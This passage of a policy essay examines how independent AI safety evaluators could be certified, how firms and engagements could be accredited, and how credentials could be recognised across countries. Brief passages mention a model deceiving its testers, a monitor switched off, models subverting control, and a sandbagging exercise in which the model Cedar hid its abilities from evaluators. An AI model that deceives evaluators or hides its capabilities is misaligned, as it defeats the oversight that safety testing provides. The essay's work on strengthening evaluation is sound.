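Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked credible partners but fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Competence isn't on that list, so a certificate would not help a candidate whom OpenAI wanted to reject. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will report its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

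Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If Transluce found that the internal model was deceiving its testers, it could not include that in the public report. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo has a different restriction. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An evaluator who reads logs well may find the missing week herself. This is therefore the only clause in the four agreements for which a practical exam would give outsiders useful information, though the evaluator would still need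 OpenAI to give her the logs.

### Credits from the company under investigation

OpenAI, whose agents METR was investigating, gave METR the roughly $400,000 in credits that Ottenheimer objected to. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The credits were about 0.6 per cent of that, so METR could probably have paid for the work itself, and a gift of that size seems unlikely to have bought a favourable finding.

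The credits also meant that an OpenAI model read much of the evidence about OpenAI's agents. If the model tended to miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, its summaries might have left out what the investigators needed. A certified investigator might have known to repeat a sample of the analysis with another company's model. But only METR as an organisation could refuse the credits, so a rule about that fits most naturally in the accreditation of firms.

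### The person, the firm and the engagement

A government or a profession can approve three different things: the evaluator, her employer, or the terms of one job.

| | Person | Firm | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver checks | Skill and conduct | Ownership, funding, security, range of skills | Payment, access, redactions, conflicts |
| How long approval lasts | A year or more | Several years, with inspections | One report |
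| What it misses | Pressure from the employer or client | A weak team sent by a strong firm | Whether the team is any good |
| Existing example | ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Singapore's accredited testers | AEF-1 disclosures |

Transluce plans to use the AEF-1 reporting standard for its OpenAI report. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce will therefore disclose the conditions it worked under using a standard it helped to produce. This is normal in young professions and much better than disclosing nothing, but it invites scrutiny of the standard.

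Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man co-founds an AI developer, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

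Several of these conflicts are personal and would be hard for a firm to detect. An employer may not know about an evaluator's job offer or a sister's shares. A personal credential could help by requiring holders to declare such ties before each engagement or lose the credential. Bak-Coleman raises another problem, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. A personal credential can't help with this, and accrediting the firm doesn't fix it either. To fix it, the developer would have to give up its power to choose its evaluators, through a law or a long contract that it can't cancel.

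### Which audits governments should do themselves

At present, developers mostly decide how much outside assessment they need. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes such assessments as a complement to internal ones, "where appropriate". In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, to find a better rule. The regimes cover aircraft, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

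One study of auditing scored each industry it covered on how severe and uncertain its risks are, how costly it is to check a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how concentrated the market is. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, company staff help collect the evidence, while public bodies judge it and oversee the auditors.

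The study also compares types of auditor. A public body has legal powers and security clearances but is slow to add staff. An auditor hired by the company is more flexible but has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Private auditors appointed by a public body fall between the two.

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Under their proposal, private firms could test models from the outside and audit a company's governance and security, with public oversight. The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 are closer to the reverse, since the developers gave some of the deepest access on offer to private organisations they had picked themselves.

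The evidence for the recommendation is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the industry's risks, and did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They also estimate, in what they call rough figures, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for auditing AI.

Those people would be expensive to hire. The study uses salaries to measure how rare a skill is, and lists a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst. METR has advertised research jobs at two to nearly four times that. The UK government has recruited evaluators for its institute, but few other governments have tried to do so on that scale.

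A personal credential would be most useful for the middle option, where a public body appoints private auditors, because a small agency with no laboratory has to choose between evaluators whose work it can't judge. Anthropic and the UK's institute don't have that problem.

### Auditing the auditors

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Firms that audit listed companies must register with it. The board inspects samples of their audits and can fine or bar firms and individual accountants. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's rules, and most of the board's money comes from fees on listed companies.

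Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for frontier AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the nonprofit could hold auditors accountable by revoking their accreditation. They also call for standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

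An inspector could check whether the logs of a finished evaluation support its conclusion, and whether the certified people listed on the report did the work. Exams and disclosure forms do not provide these checks.

In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid $50 million to settle charges that it had used leaked information about which audits the accounting board planned to inspect, and that its staff had cheated on training exams.

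Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the accounting model does little to solve the payment problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single institution to provide accreditation, funding and independence. The federation complains that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This describes most embedded assessments well, but "entirely" is too strong, because the UK's institute is a government body that designs its own tests.

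A clearinghouse could, for instance, collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself. Evaluators would then have no financial reason to please developers. But if the clearinghouse also accredited firms, it would have a new conflict of interest. Withdrawing a firm's accreditation would mean admitting that it had funded bad work, so it might delay doing so. Separate bodies for funding and accreditation would avoid this conflict but require a second bureaucracy.

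### Capture, cost and too few firms

Critics doubt that any such body could stay independent of the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces shared funders and overlapping staff among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic if accountants' independence rules applied, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

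The usual argument against strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. This is a good reason to let people with industry ties test models, but a much weaker reason to let them run the body that disciplines testers, which needs investigators and lawyers at least as much as machine learning researchers. Congress limited accountants to two of the five seats on the accounting board for much the same reason.

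Capture could also be less obvious. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. An accredited firm's favourable report might persuade a court or a minister even if the firm had seen only a small part of the developer's work. Printing the access terms at the front of the report would help if people read them.

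Accreditation would take a larger share of a small firm's budget than a large one's. Suppose it costs $100,000 a year in fees and staff time. If evaluators spent roughly $460,000 per employee, as AVERI planned to, accreditation would take about 2 per cent of a ten-person firm's budget and about 22 per cent of the budget of an evaluator working alone. The scheme could base its fees on firm size, or let freelancers work under an accredited firm's name.

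Funding for the field as a whole is less of a problem. If Anthropic and Accenture spend a combined $2 billion over five years, they could employ nearly 900 people at AVERI's rate. That is probably more than outside organisations employ for this work today, so the field is short of people and of firms to employ them.

The shortage of firms weakens the overseer's main threat, which is to close a firm. Suppose twelve firms have accreditation, only four can test for biological risk, and two of those have conflicts with the developer in question. If the overseer closes one of the remaining two, the other has no competitor. Financial regulators have faced this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large firms auditing most big companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract when none has enough expertise alone, which would let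 more small firms take part.

A personal credential is useful here because it lets the overseer impose a smaller penalty. If one of METR's 35 people falsified a result, the overseer could bar that person and leave the other 34 at work. A threat is more likely to change behaviour if the overseer could realistically carry it out, and this may be a better argument for certifying individuals than the exam's value as a test of skill.

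### A report with a name on it

The three kinds of approval could work together in one engagement. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit rules for AI, already combines several of their parts in one scheme. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) has sections on accredited certification bodies, independence, collusion, licensing and a code of ethics.

Suppose a developer needs an outside evaluation of whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen. It hires an accredited firm, which has shown an accreditor that it keeps data secure, that no developer owns it, and that no client can tie the firm's fee to the findings. The firm appoints a lead evaluator with a current credential and a biology endorsement. She leads a virologist and two engineers, who don't need credentials.

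Before work starts, the firm and the developer publish the main terms. The lead evaluator signs the final report in her own name, and her signature confirms that:

- she directed the work and checked the evidence for the main conclusions;
- the team had the skills the job needed, or the report says what was missing;
- she has declared her financial, family and employment ties to the developer;
- the report describes every refusal of access and every redaction that affected a conclusion.

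British company audits work in a similar way. A named individual, the senior statutory auditor, signs the report on behalf of the firm.

The signature would give the evaluator some power inside her firm. She could refuse to sign if a manager wanted to soften a finding before the developer saw it. The firm could look for a more obliging certified colleague, so it should have to tell the accreditor whenever the signatory changes and why. Because each specialty would have only a few certified people, replacing her might also take a while.

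The report also needs a claim specific enough to sign. Cotra complains that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. The OpenAI pilot has four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert control. An evaluator can reasonably sign a statement about one of these, but nobody should sign a statement that a model is safe.

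The firm should carry the insurance and be liable if a careless report leads to a loss. An evaluator earning $300,000 could never cover the damage from a pathogen, and she would be foolish to sign a report that exposed her to that claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, so a careless firm would still be liable. The individual evaluator would risk her credential, and with it much of her career.

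### Who could take the credential away

In the trades, the province that issued a certificate deals with misconduct. Provincial laws generally let the authority suspend or cancel a certificate, for example if the holder obtained it by fraud. Because thirteen governments handle misconduct, the CCDA doesn't have to judge anyone's behaviour.

Evaluators have no such authority behind them. Each country's issuing body would have to hear complaints, pay for investigations and defend itself in court if a former holder sued. Reasonable grounds for withdrawal would include inventing or hiding results, concealing a conflict of interest, signing a report without checking it, leaking confidential material and cheating in the exam. The rule on leaks needs to exempt an evaluator who reports a serious danger to a regulator, since some agreements forbid her to publish it.

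Evaluators should not lose their credential for honest mistakes. In the UK's sandbagging exercise, the team did 160 hours of competent work and still recommended deploying Cedar, a model that was hiding its abilities almost everywhere. If evaluators could lose their credential for a result like that, they would learn to call every model dangerous. The annual practical exam is a better way to deal with repeated mistakes.

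Developers will sometimes complain about evaluators whose findings they dislike. The body should hear these complaints, because a developer may be the only one who knows about a leak. But no employee of a developer should sit on the panel, and the published decision should name the complainant.

As in a voluntary trade, evaluators who lost the credential could still do the work. Losing it would matter only if firms, governments or buyers insisted on a certified signatory.

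Proving misconduct would also be harder than in the trades. An inspector who doubts an electrician's work can open the wall to check it. The records of an embedded evaluation are on the developer's machines, so an access agreement would need a clause letting the certifying body read them in confidence. Without that clause, the body could act only on misconduct visible in the published report, and an evaluator who had hidden a result would face little risk of discipline.

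## Getting the credential recognised in other countries

No treaty obliges one country to accept another's AI safety evaluators. Other professions have won recognition abroad through trade agreements, compacts between states, practice rights, international registers and accredited certificates. Where holders gained a legal right, regulators or legislatures had to agree to it, and that usually took years. An accredited certificate doesn't require government consent, but nobody has to honour it. Evaluators would probably have to start with an accredited certificate, then persuade a few governments to accept each other's exam results.

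| Route | Who must agree | How long it took | What the holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement (architects, Canada and the EU) | Governments, professional bodies and all of Canada's architecture regulators | Eight years | Recognition as an architect, after a short course in Canada |
| Compact (nurses, US states) | Each state's legislature | Three years to start, 25 more to reach 43 jurisdictions | The right to practise in every member state |
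| Practice rights (accountants, US states) | Each state's legislature | Roughly a decade | The right to serve clients in other states on one licence |
| International register (engineers and technologists) | National professional bodies | More than a decade | A title that can shorten local checks |
| Accredited certificate (ISO/IEC 17024) | One accreditor | Under three years for the first in AI management | Evidence that the exam was properly run |

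### Architects moving between Canada and the EU

Canada and the EU have provisionally applied their trade agreement, CETA, since September 2017. It includes a procedure for mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's certificate without retesting the holder. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, professional bodies on both sides recommend an agreement and explain its likely benefits. Regulators then negotiate the terms, and a joint committee of officials gives them legal force.

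Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Sidhu announces launch of mutual recognition agreement for architects* (2026) describes the EU–Canada agreement for architects as the first mutual recognition agreement for professional services under any Canadian free trade deal. The joint committee adopted it in October 2024, and it became binding on 18 December 2025, according to the Architects' Council of Europe's *EU–Canada Mutual Recognition Agreement for Architects Enters into Force*. Every member of Canada's national group of architecture regulators had to ratify the agreement before it could take effect.

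The Joint Committee on Mutual Recognition of Professional Qualifications' *Decision No 1/2024* (2024) sets out the terms. An architect needs 12 years of education, training and experience, including at least four years' practice after registration. Europeans moving to Canada must also pass a 10-hour online course on subjects such as building regulation and contracts. The host authority may require language skills, and must decide within three months of receiving a complete application. Once one province has accepted a European architect, the others can require only courses they would also require of a Canadian.

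A 12-year rule would exclude nearly every AI evaluator, because the field is too young. The agreement also covers only citizens of Canada and EU countries, so an Indian citizen registered as an architect in Ontario can't use it. Employers recruit AI evaluators internationally, so a similar clause could shut out many of the people a host country wants.

If Canada or the EU asks in writing to revoke the agreement, it lapses unless the joint committee decides otherwise within 90 days. Architects whom a host has already recognised keep their recognition.

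The larger obstacle for evaluators is that this route is open only to professions regulated in the host country, and neither Canada nor the EU regulates theirs. Recognition also doesn't include a visa. Under CETA, some professionals with a contract to supply services can get work permits of up to 12 months, with a possible 12-month extension. Such a permit could be more useful than recognition to an evaluator with a six-week contract in Dublin, if CETA's list of eligible services covers her work.

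### Nurses and accountants in the United States

American nurses need a licence from a state. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, a nurse who lives in a member state and holds a licence there can work in all the others, in person or remotely. A nurse who moves permanently has to get a licence from the new state, usually within 30 to 90 days. Each nurse therefore has one home authority at a time, which would also be a sensible rule for evaluators.

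When the national council of nursing boards endorsed the compact in 1997, the states had been using the same nurse licensing exam since 1994. Four states put the compact into effect in 2000. A state joins by passing a law that mirrors the compact's model text, and its nursing board then takes about a year to implement it (DePasquale and Stange, 2016, *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*).

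Fourteen states joined the original nurse licensure compact in its first two years, but growth then slowed. Some people blamed weak rules on criminal background checks, according to Brookings' *Nurse licensure compacts before, during, and after COVID*. A revised compact with 11 uniform licensing requirements replaced the original in 2018, and nine more states joined within two years. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing counted 43 member jurisdictions in the 2025 fiscal year. Massachusetts passed its compact law more than a decade after legislators first proposed one, according to The Boston Globe's *Nurses licensed out-of-state will soon be able to work in Mass* (2024).

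Some nursing boards opposed the compact because they expected to lose fee income and control over discipline, and to give up power to the joint commission that runs the compact. Unions feared that travelling nurses would push down wages. Oregon dropped the idea in 2016 after its nurses' association objected.

The pandemic led every governor to issue orders within weeks that let nurses from other states work more freely. The compact had not achieved this in 20 years, though most of these permissions had expired by September 2022. A serious AI incident might create similar urgency, and a government that already had a list of certified foreign evaluators could act faster.

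Accountants have gone further than nurses in practising across state lines. A certified public accountant licensed in one state can generally serve clients in another without applying for anything. Most states passed laws allowing this in the late 2000s, about a decade after the profession's model law first included it. The right depended largely on whether the home state's licensing rules matched the model law, which became a problem once states began to change those rules.

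In 2025 the accountants' professional institute and the national association of state boards, NASBA (2025), approved a new route to a licence that requires a bachelor's degree with an accounting concentration, two years' experience and the usual exam. They also made the right to practise in other states depend on the individual accountant instead of the home state. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) describes the mobility changes as following from the new route. By spring 2026 nearly half the states had adopted similar routes, and the Illinois CPA Society (2026) warned that uneven adoption was complicating work across state lines.

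National schemes for evaluators would diverge much faster than accounting rules have. Recognition should therefore depend on which exam a person passed and when. If it depended on the country, and one government relaxed its rules, all of that country's evaluators could lose their recognition abroad, including those who had passed the earlier, harder exam.

### Registers and accredited certificates

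Engineering bodies in six countries agreed in 1989 to accept each other's accredited degrees. International registers of experienced engineers and technologists followed more than a decade later. Canada's international engineering technologist title, for example, requires national certification, seven years' practical experience, two years in a managerial or supervisory role and a record of professional development. Bodies in Australia, Britain, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa recognise the title. Registration can make it easier to apply abroad, but it does not replace a local licence where the law requires one.

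Evaluators could copy the register fairly easily, but a register only works if national bodies have already certified the people on it, and no national body certifies evaluators yet.

A body that certifies people under ISO/IEC 17024 can seek accreditation in one country and have it recognised in others. National accreditors inspect each other's work and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Since January 2026, the Global Accreditation Cooperation has run this arrangement in place of two older organisations. TRECCERT says its accredited certificates in AI management are therefore recognised globally.

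Accreditation carries across borders only in a narrow sense. A hospital in Leeds can rely on the American accreditor's finding that TRECCERT runs its exams properly, without the British accreditor repeating the inspection. But the hospital doesn't have to hire anyone who passed. Two accredited bodies can also test different things under similar titles, so evaluators would need one shared scheme that every national body used for its exams. Accreditation is still the most practical way to begin, because it requires only a scheme, a certification body and an accreditor willing to assess that body.

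### Whether recognition makes people move

Economists have studied whether licensing keeps Americans from moving between states, and whether recognising out-of-state licences helps. Their estimates range from no effect to quite large ones.

*Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (Johnson and Kleiner, 2018) used survey data from 2005 to 2015 on 22 occupations that every state licenses. People in these occupations moved between states 28 per cent less than other workers, but much of the gap has little to do with licences. For example, a hairdresser who moves 300 miles loses her clients even if she stays in the same state. When Johnson and Kleiner compared only people who had moved at least 50 miles and lived outside the state of their birth, the gap fell to 5 per cent. It was 7 per cent in occupations with a state-specific exam and 2 per cent in those with only national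 exams.

This is mildly encouraging for a shared exam, though Johnson and Kleiner state in the 2018 draft that their method cannot establish cause. The estimate is also unstable, since they had put the gap for occupations with state exams at 36 per cent in an earlier draft. In the version published in 2020, they conclude that licensing reduces moves but explains only a small part of the long decline in American migration.

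The 2018 draft classed pharmacists as having a state-specific exam because many states add a test on local law to the national exam. The comparison therefore can't show whether a short law test deters people as much as a full retest does. This matters because host countries will probably want evaluators to take a law test.

Studies of the nurse compact conflict directly. DePasquale and Stange used data on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers from 1990 to 2012, and compared nurses in states that had joined with nurses in states that had not. They used other health workers, whom the compact didn't affect, as a second comparison group. They found no effect on employment, hours, earnings or the likelihood of working across a state line, even in counties that bordered another member state. Young nurses may have moved somewhat more, but that estimate was imprecise.

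Brookings compares this result with a study by Shakya, Ghosh and Norris, which found that nurses in the compact were 11 per cent more likely to move to and work in other member states. The two findings may be compatible, because few nurses move in any year and an 11 per cent increase could involve too few people to change a state's supply. DePasquale and Stange also found that adding the other health workers changed some of their results, which suggests that in simpler comparisons a change in the wider health care market can look like an effect of the compact. The evidence for a large effect on supply is weak, but a small effect on moves remains plausible.

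The similar compact for doctors had a small effect. *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, 2023), which also relied on states joining at different times, found 3 per cent more out-of-state practices among doctors whose main state took part.

Recognition seems to matter more where the previous barrier was high. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Bae and Timmons examined 18 states that began to accept most outside licences between 2013 and 2021. Employment among licensed people rose by 0.98 percentage points relative to unlicensed people. Among those whose licences had been hardest to transfer, moves into these states rose by 48.4 per cent, though only from roughly 1.6 to 2.4 per cent (0.77 percentage points).

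The largest effect was among military spouses, who had no choice about moving. Bae's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that faster licensing raised employment among spouses who had just moved between states by 7.8 percentage points, or about 17 per cent, using data from 45 states between 2011 and 2019. Most of the new jobs were in licensed occupations.

In *Labor Market Effects of Spatial Licensing Requirements*, Cascino, Tamayo and Vetter (2021) found that accountants' wages fell and employment did not change after states opened their markets to outside accountants. Established evaluators might therefore resist cross-border recognition of the credential once the shortage of evaluators eases.

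These studies measure the effect of removing legal barriers, but most evaluation work faces no such barrier. Recognition would therefore do little at first to make evaluators more mobile. It could still save foreign buyers from having to judge unfamiliar CVs, though none of the studies measured that. If several governments introduce their own compulsory exams in the next few years, their results for the least portable licences will be the most relevant.

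### What is different about frontier AI

A certified evaluator can't expect access to a frontier model the way a licensed nurse can expect to see patients, because governments and developers may both refuse it on security grounds. Governments do not seem to have published general rules on which foreigners may evaluate frontier models, but they have older powers that could apply. American export law, for instance, can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. Work on classified material requires a security clearance, which often depends on citizenship.

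Publishing test material can also be dangerous. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for publishing as much as possible about evaluations, but would withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets, and methods for getting past safeguards. Publication could help criminals and let models learn the answers in training.

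An international exam therefore can't include the most sensitive biology questions. The common exam could use harmless substitutes, such as a question about growing laboratory yeast, and each country could keep its own biology endorsement for work with restricted material. A foreign evaluator with the common credential could then design the test and check its statistics, while a cleared local colleague handled the hazardous answers. This would be slower, but governments wouldn't have to share anything secret.

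A host country should ask for a language only if the work needs it. An evaluator in Tokyo who reads English logs from a hacking test may need no Japanese, but she would need it to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Japanese. Legal knowledge is easier to handle, because a course like the architects' could cover California's audit rules or the EU's code of practice in a few hours.

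When evaluators work remotely, it may be unclear which country's licensing rules apply, a problem the trades rarely face. American nurses generally have to be licensed in the state where the patient is, even if they give advice by video. If Britain licensed evaluators, it would have to decide whether the rule applied when the evaluator, the developer or the model's users were in Britain. If these were in three different countries and each required a licence, the evaluator might need three licences to run one test.

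The leading developers are also in very few countries, mostly the United States and China. States in the nurse compact both send and receive nurses, so each can offer the others something. Canada and Singapore could offer foreign evaluators access to far fewer frontier developers. The United States has less to gain from an exchange, since its developers can already hire whomever they like. The developers' consent may matter more than the government's. For example, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and a treaty between Canada and the United Kingdom wouldn't change that.

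Rivalry between governments limits how far any scheme can spread. China does not belong to the international network of government AI institutes. The United States is a member, but NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Government bodies normally do this, but it could draw a shared standard into a dispute over trade or chips. The scheme would be safer if no single government could suspend it.

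### Who could do the CCDA's job

Once the provincial and territorial officials on the CCDA agree on an exam, they can use it in their own jurisdictions. No international body for AI evaluation has members who can adopt a shared exam in their own countries.

The closest candidate for recognising the credential across countries is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. It was formed in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and agreed to concentrate on the science of measurement, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement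 and evaluations driven forward*. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

The AI Security Institute describes the current purpose of the network of AI institutes as building internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. That doesn't include certifying people, and most of the member institutes could not certify anyone in their own countries either. Some also employ evaluators, so they would be examining their own staff.

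The guidance shows how much the members can agree on. They took 20 months to finish it, and it covers automatically graded tests, mainly of what models can do. It advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, to check automatic grades against human judgement, and to record each change they make while drawing out a model's ability, with the reason and the effect. The last recommendation nearly matches the first performance criterion in the sample standard for that task, so sponsors could cite a text that ten members have already accepted.

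But the guidance leaves out safeguard tests, AI agents, the model's tendency to misbehave, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. A person could follow all of it and still not know how to run Zero Energy. The members plan to work on agents next. At this pace, guidance on the rest of the sample standard would take several more years, though the members may write later documents faster now that they have a format.

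The AI Evaluator Forum could move faster, and its AEF-1 reporting standard is already in use. But its members employ the people who would sit the exam, and critics already object to the members' shared funders. The Global Accreditation Cooperation has the widest reach, but accreditors do not write certification schemes for professions.

A small new council would probably work best. Each country that joined would appoint one body to issue the credential and send one representative to the council. The network's institutes could advise on technical content, and the Forum's members could nominate people to write questions, but neither group would decide who passed. As in Canada, one government could pay for a secretariat, which would cost little while the council had three or four members.

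A common scheme also avoids much negotiation. The network's ten members would need 45 separate agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to cover every pair, but each would join a common scheme only once.

### A path for the first few governments

Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom would be a plausible first group. The UK has promised to build a profession, Singapore has a programme for accrediting testing firms, and Canadian officials know how to run a shared trade exam. None of the three seems to have proposed anything like this, so the dates below are suggestions.

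| Step | Decision | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint issuing bodies (early 2027) | Who examines, disciplines and pays if a holder sues | A government names a body but gives it no staff |
| 2. Publish a common standard (by autumn 2027) | Which work the credential covers | Each country insists on its own version of the core |
| 3. List what hosts may add (by the end of 2027) | Which local checks are legitimate | The list grows each time a member reviews it |
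| 4. Mark the same candidates (2028) | How closely results must match | One body passes many people whom the others fail |
| 5. Accept each other's passes (2029) | Whether a memorandum is enough | Hosts retest holders on skills they have already shown |
| 6. Persuade buyers to use it (2029–30) | Which public contracts will ask for it | Job advertisements and tenders never mention it |
| 7. Consider legal force (after 2030) | Whether to seek a compact, a trade clause or neither | Regulators write separate exams of their own |

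The standard in step 2, like the sample standard, should cover only model testing at first, because testers agree more about their tasks than auditors do and the law on testing varies less. It should appear before California's criteria for independent verification organisations are due on 1 January 2028.

The list in step 3 should be closed, like the one in the CFTA. Besides the usual paperwork, a host could ask for a short course on local law, proficiency in a language the job requires and, for restricted material, a security clearance. It could not ask for another exam in statistics or test design. Hosts will be tempted to add one, particularly after a scandal, and the council should require any that do to publish their reasons and set an end date for the exam.

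In step 4, all three bodies would mark the same candidates' work without seeing each other's results. A small trial would give only a rough estimate of how often they disagree. If two bodies disagreed about 3 of 30 candidates, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. Ten disagreements in 100 would narrow the range to about 5 to 18 per cent, but there may not be 100 candidates in the first year. The bodies should therefore also compare marks question by question, which would give them far more data and show which questions they disagree on.

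A memorandum between the issuing bodies would be enough for step 5, since most of the work needs no licence. It should promise a decision within about ten working days and give every host access to an online register of holders, including suspended ones. It could also let governments admit holders immediately after a serious incident, so that they wouldn't need emergency orders like those American governors had to issue for nurses. Other countries could join by passing the same marking trial. Each issuing body should seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 at this stage, to give buyers outside the group some reason to trust the certificate.

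The plan is most likely to fail at step 6. A government can make a foreign certificate acceptable, but it can't make METR or OpenAI care about it. The three governments could start by asking for a certified lead evaluator whenever a ministry or public hospital buys a test of an AI system. They could also ask the European Commission to say that the credential counts as evidence of being "adequately qualified" under the EU's code. If neither public buyers nor developers mention the credential two years after the first candidates pass, more diplomacy is unlikely to help, and the money would be better spent on testing.

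Retesting by hosts is easier to correct, because the council can find out why it happens. If most British holders pass a retest in Singapore, the retest is a waste of time and Singapore should drop it. If many fail, the British exam has a problem, and the other members should be free to suspend new recognition of British holders while Britain fixes it. Holders already accepted by a host should keep their status until their next renewal, as architects would if Canada and the EU ended their agreement.
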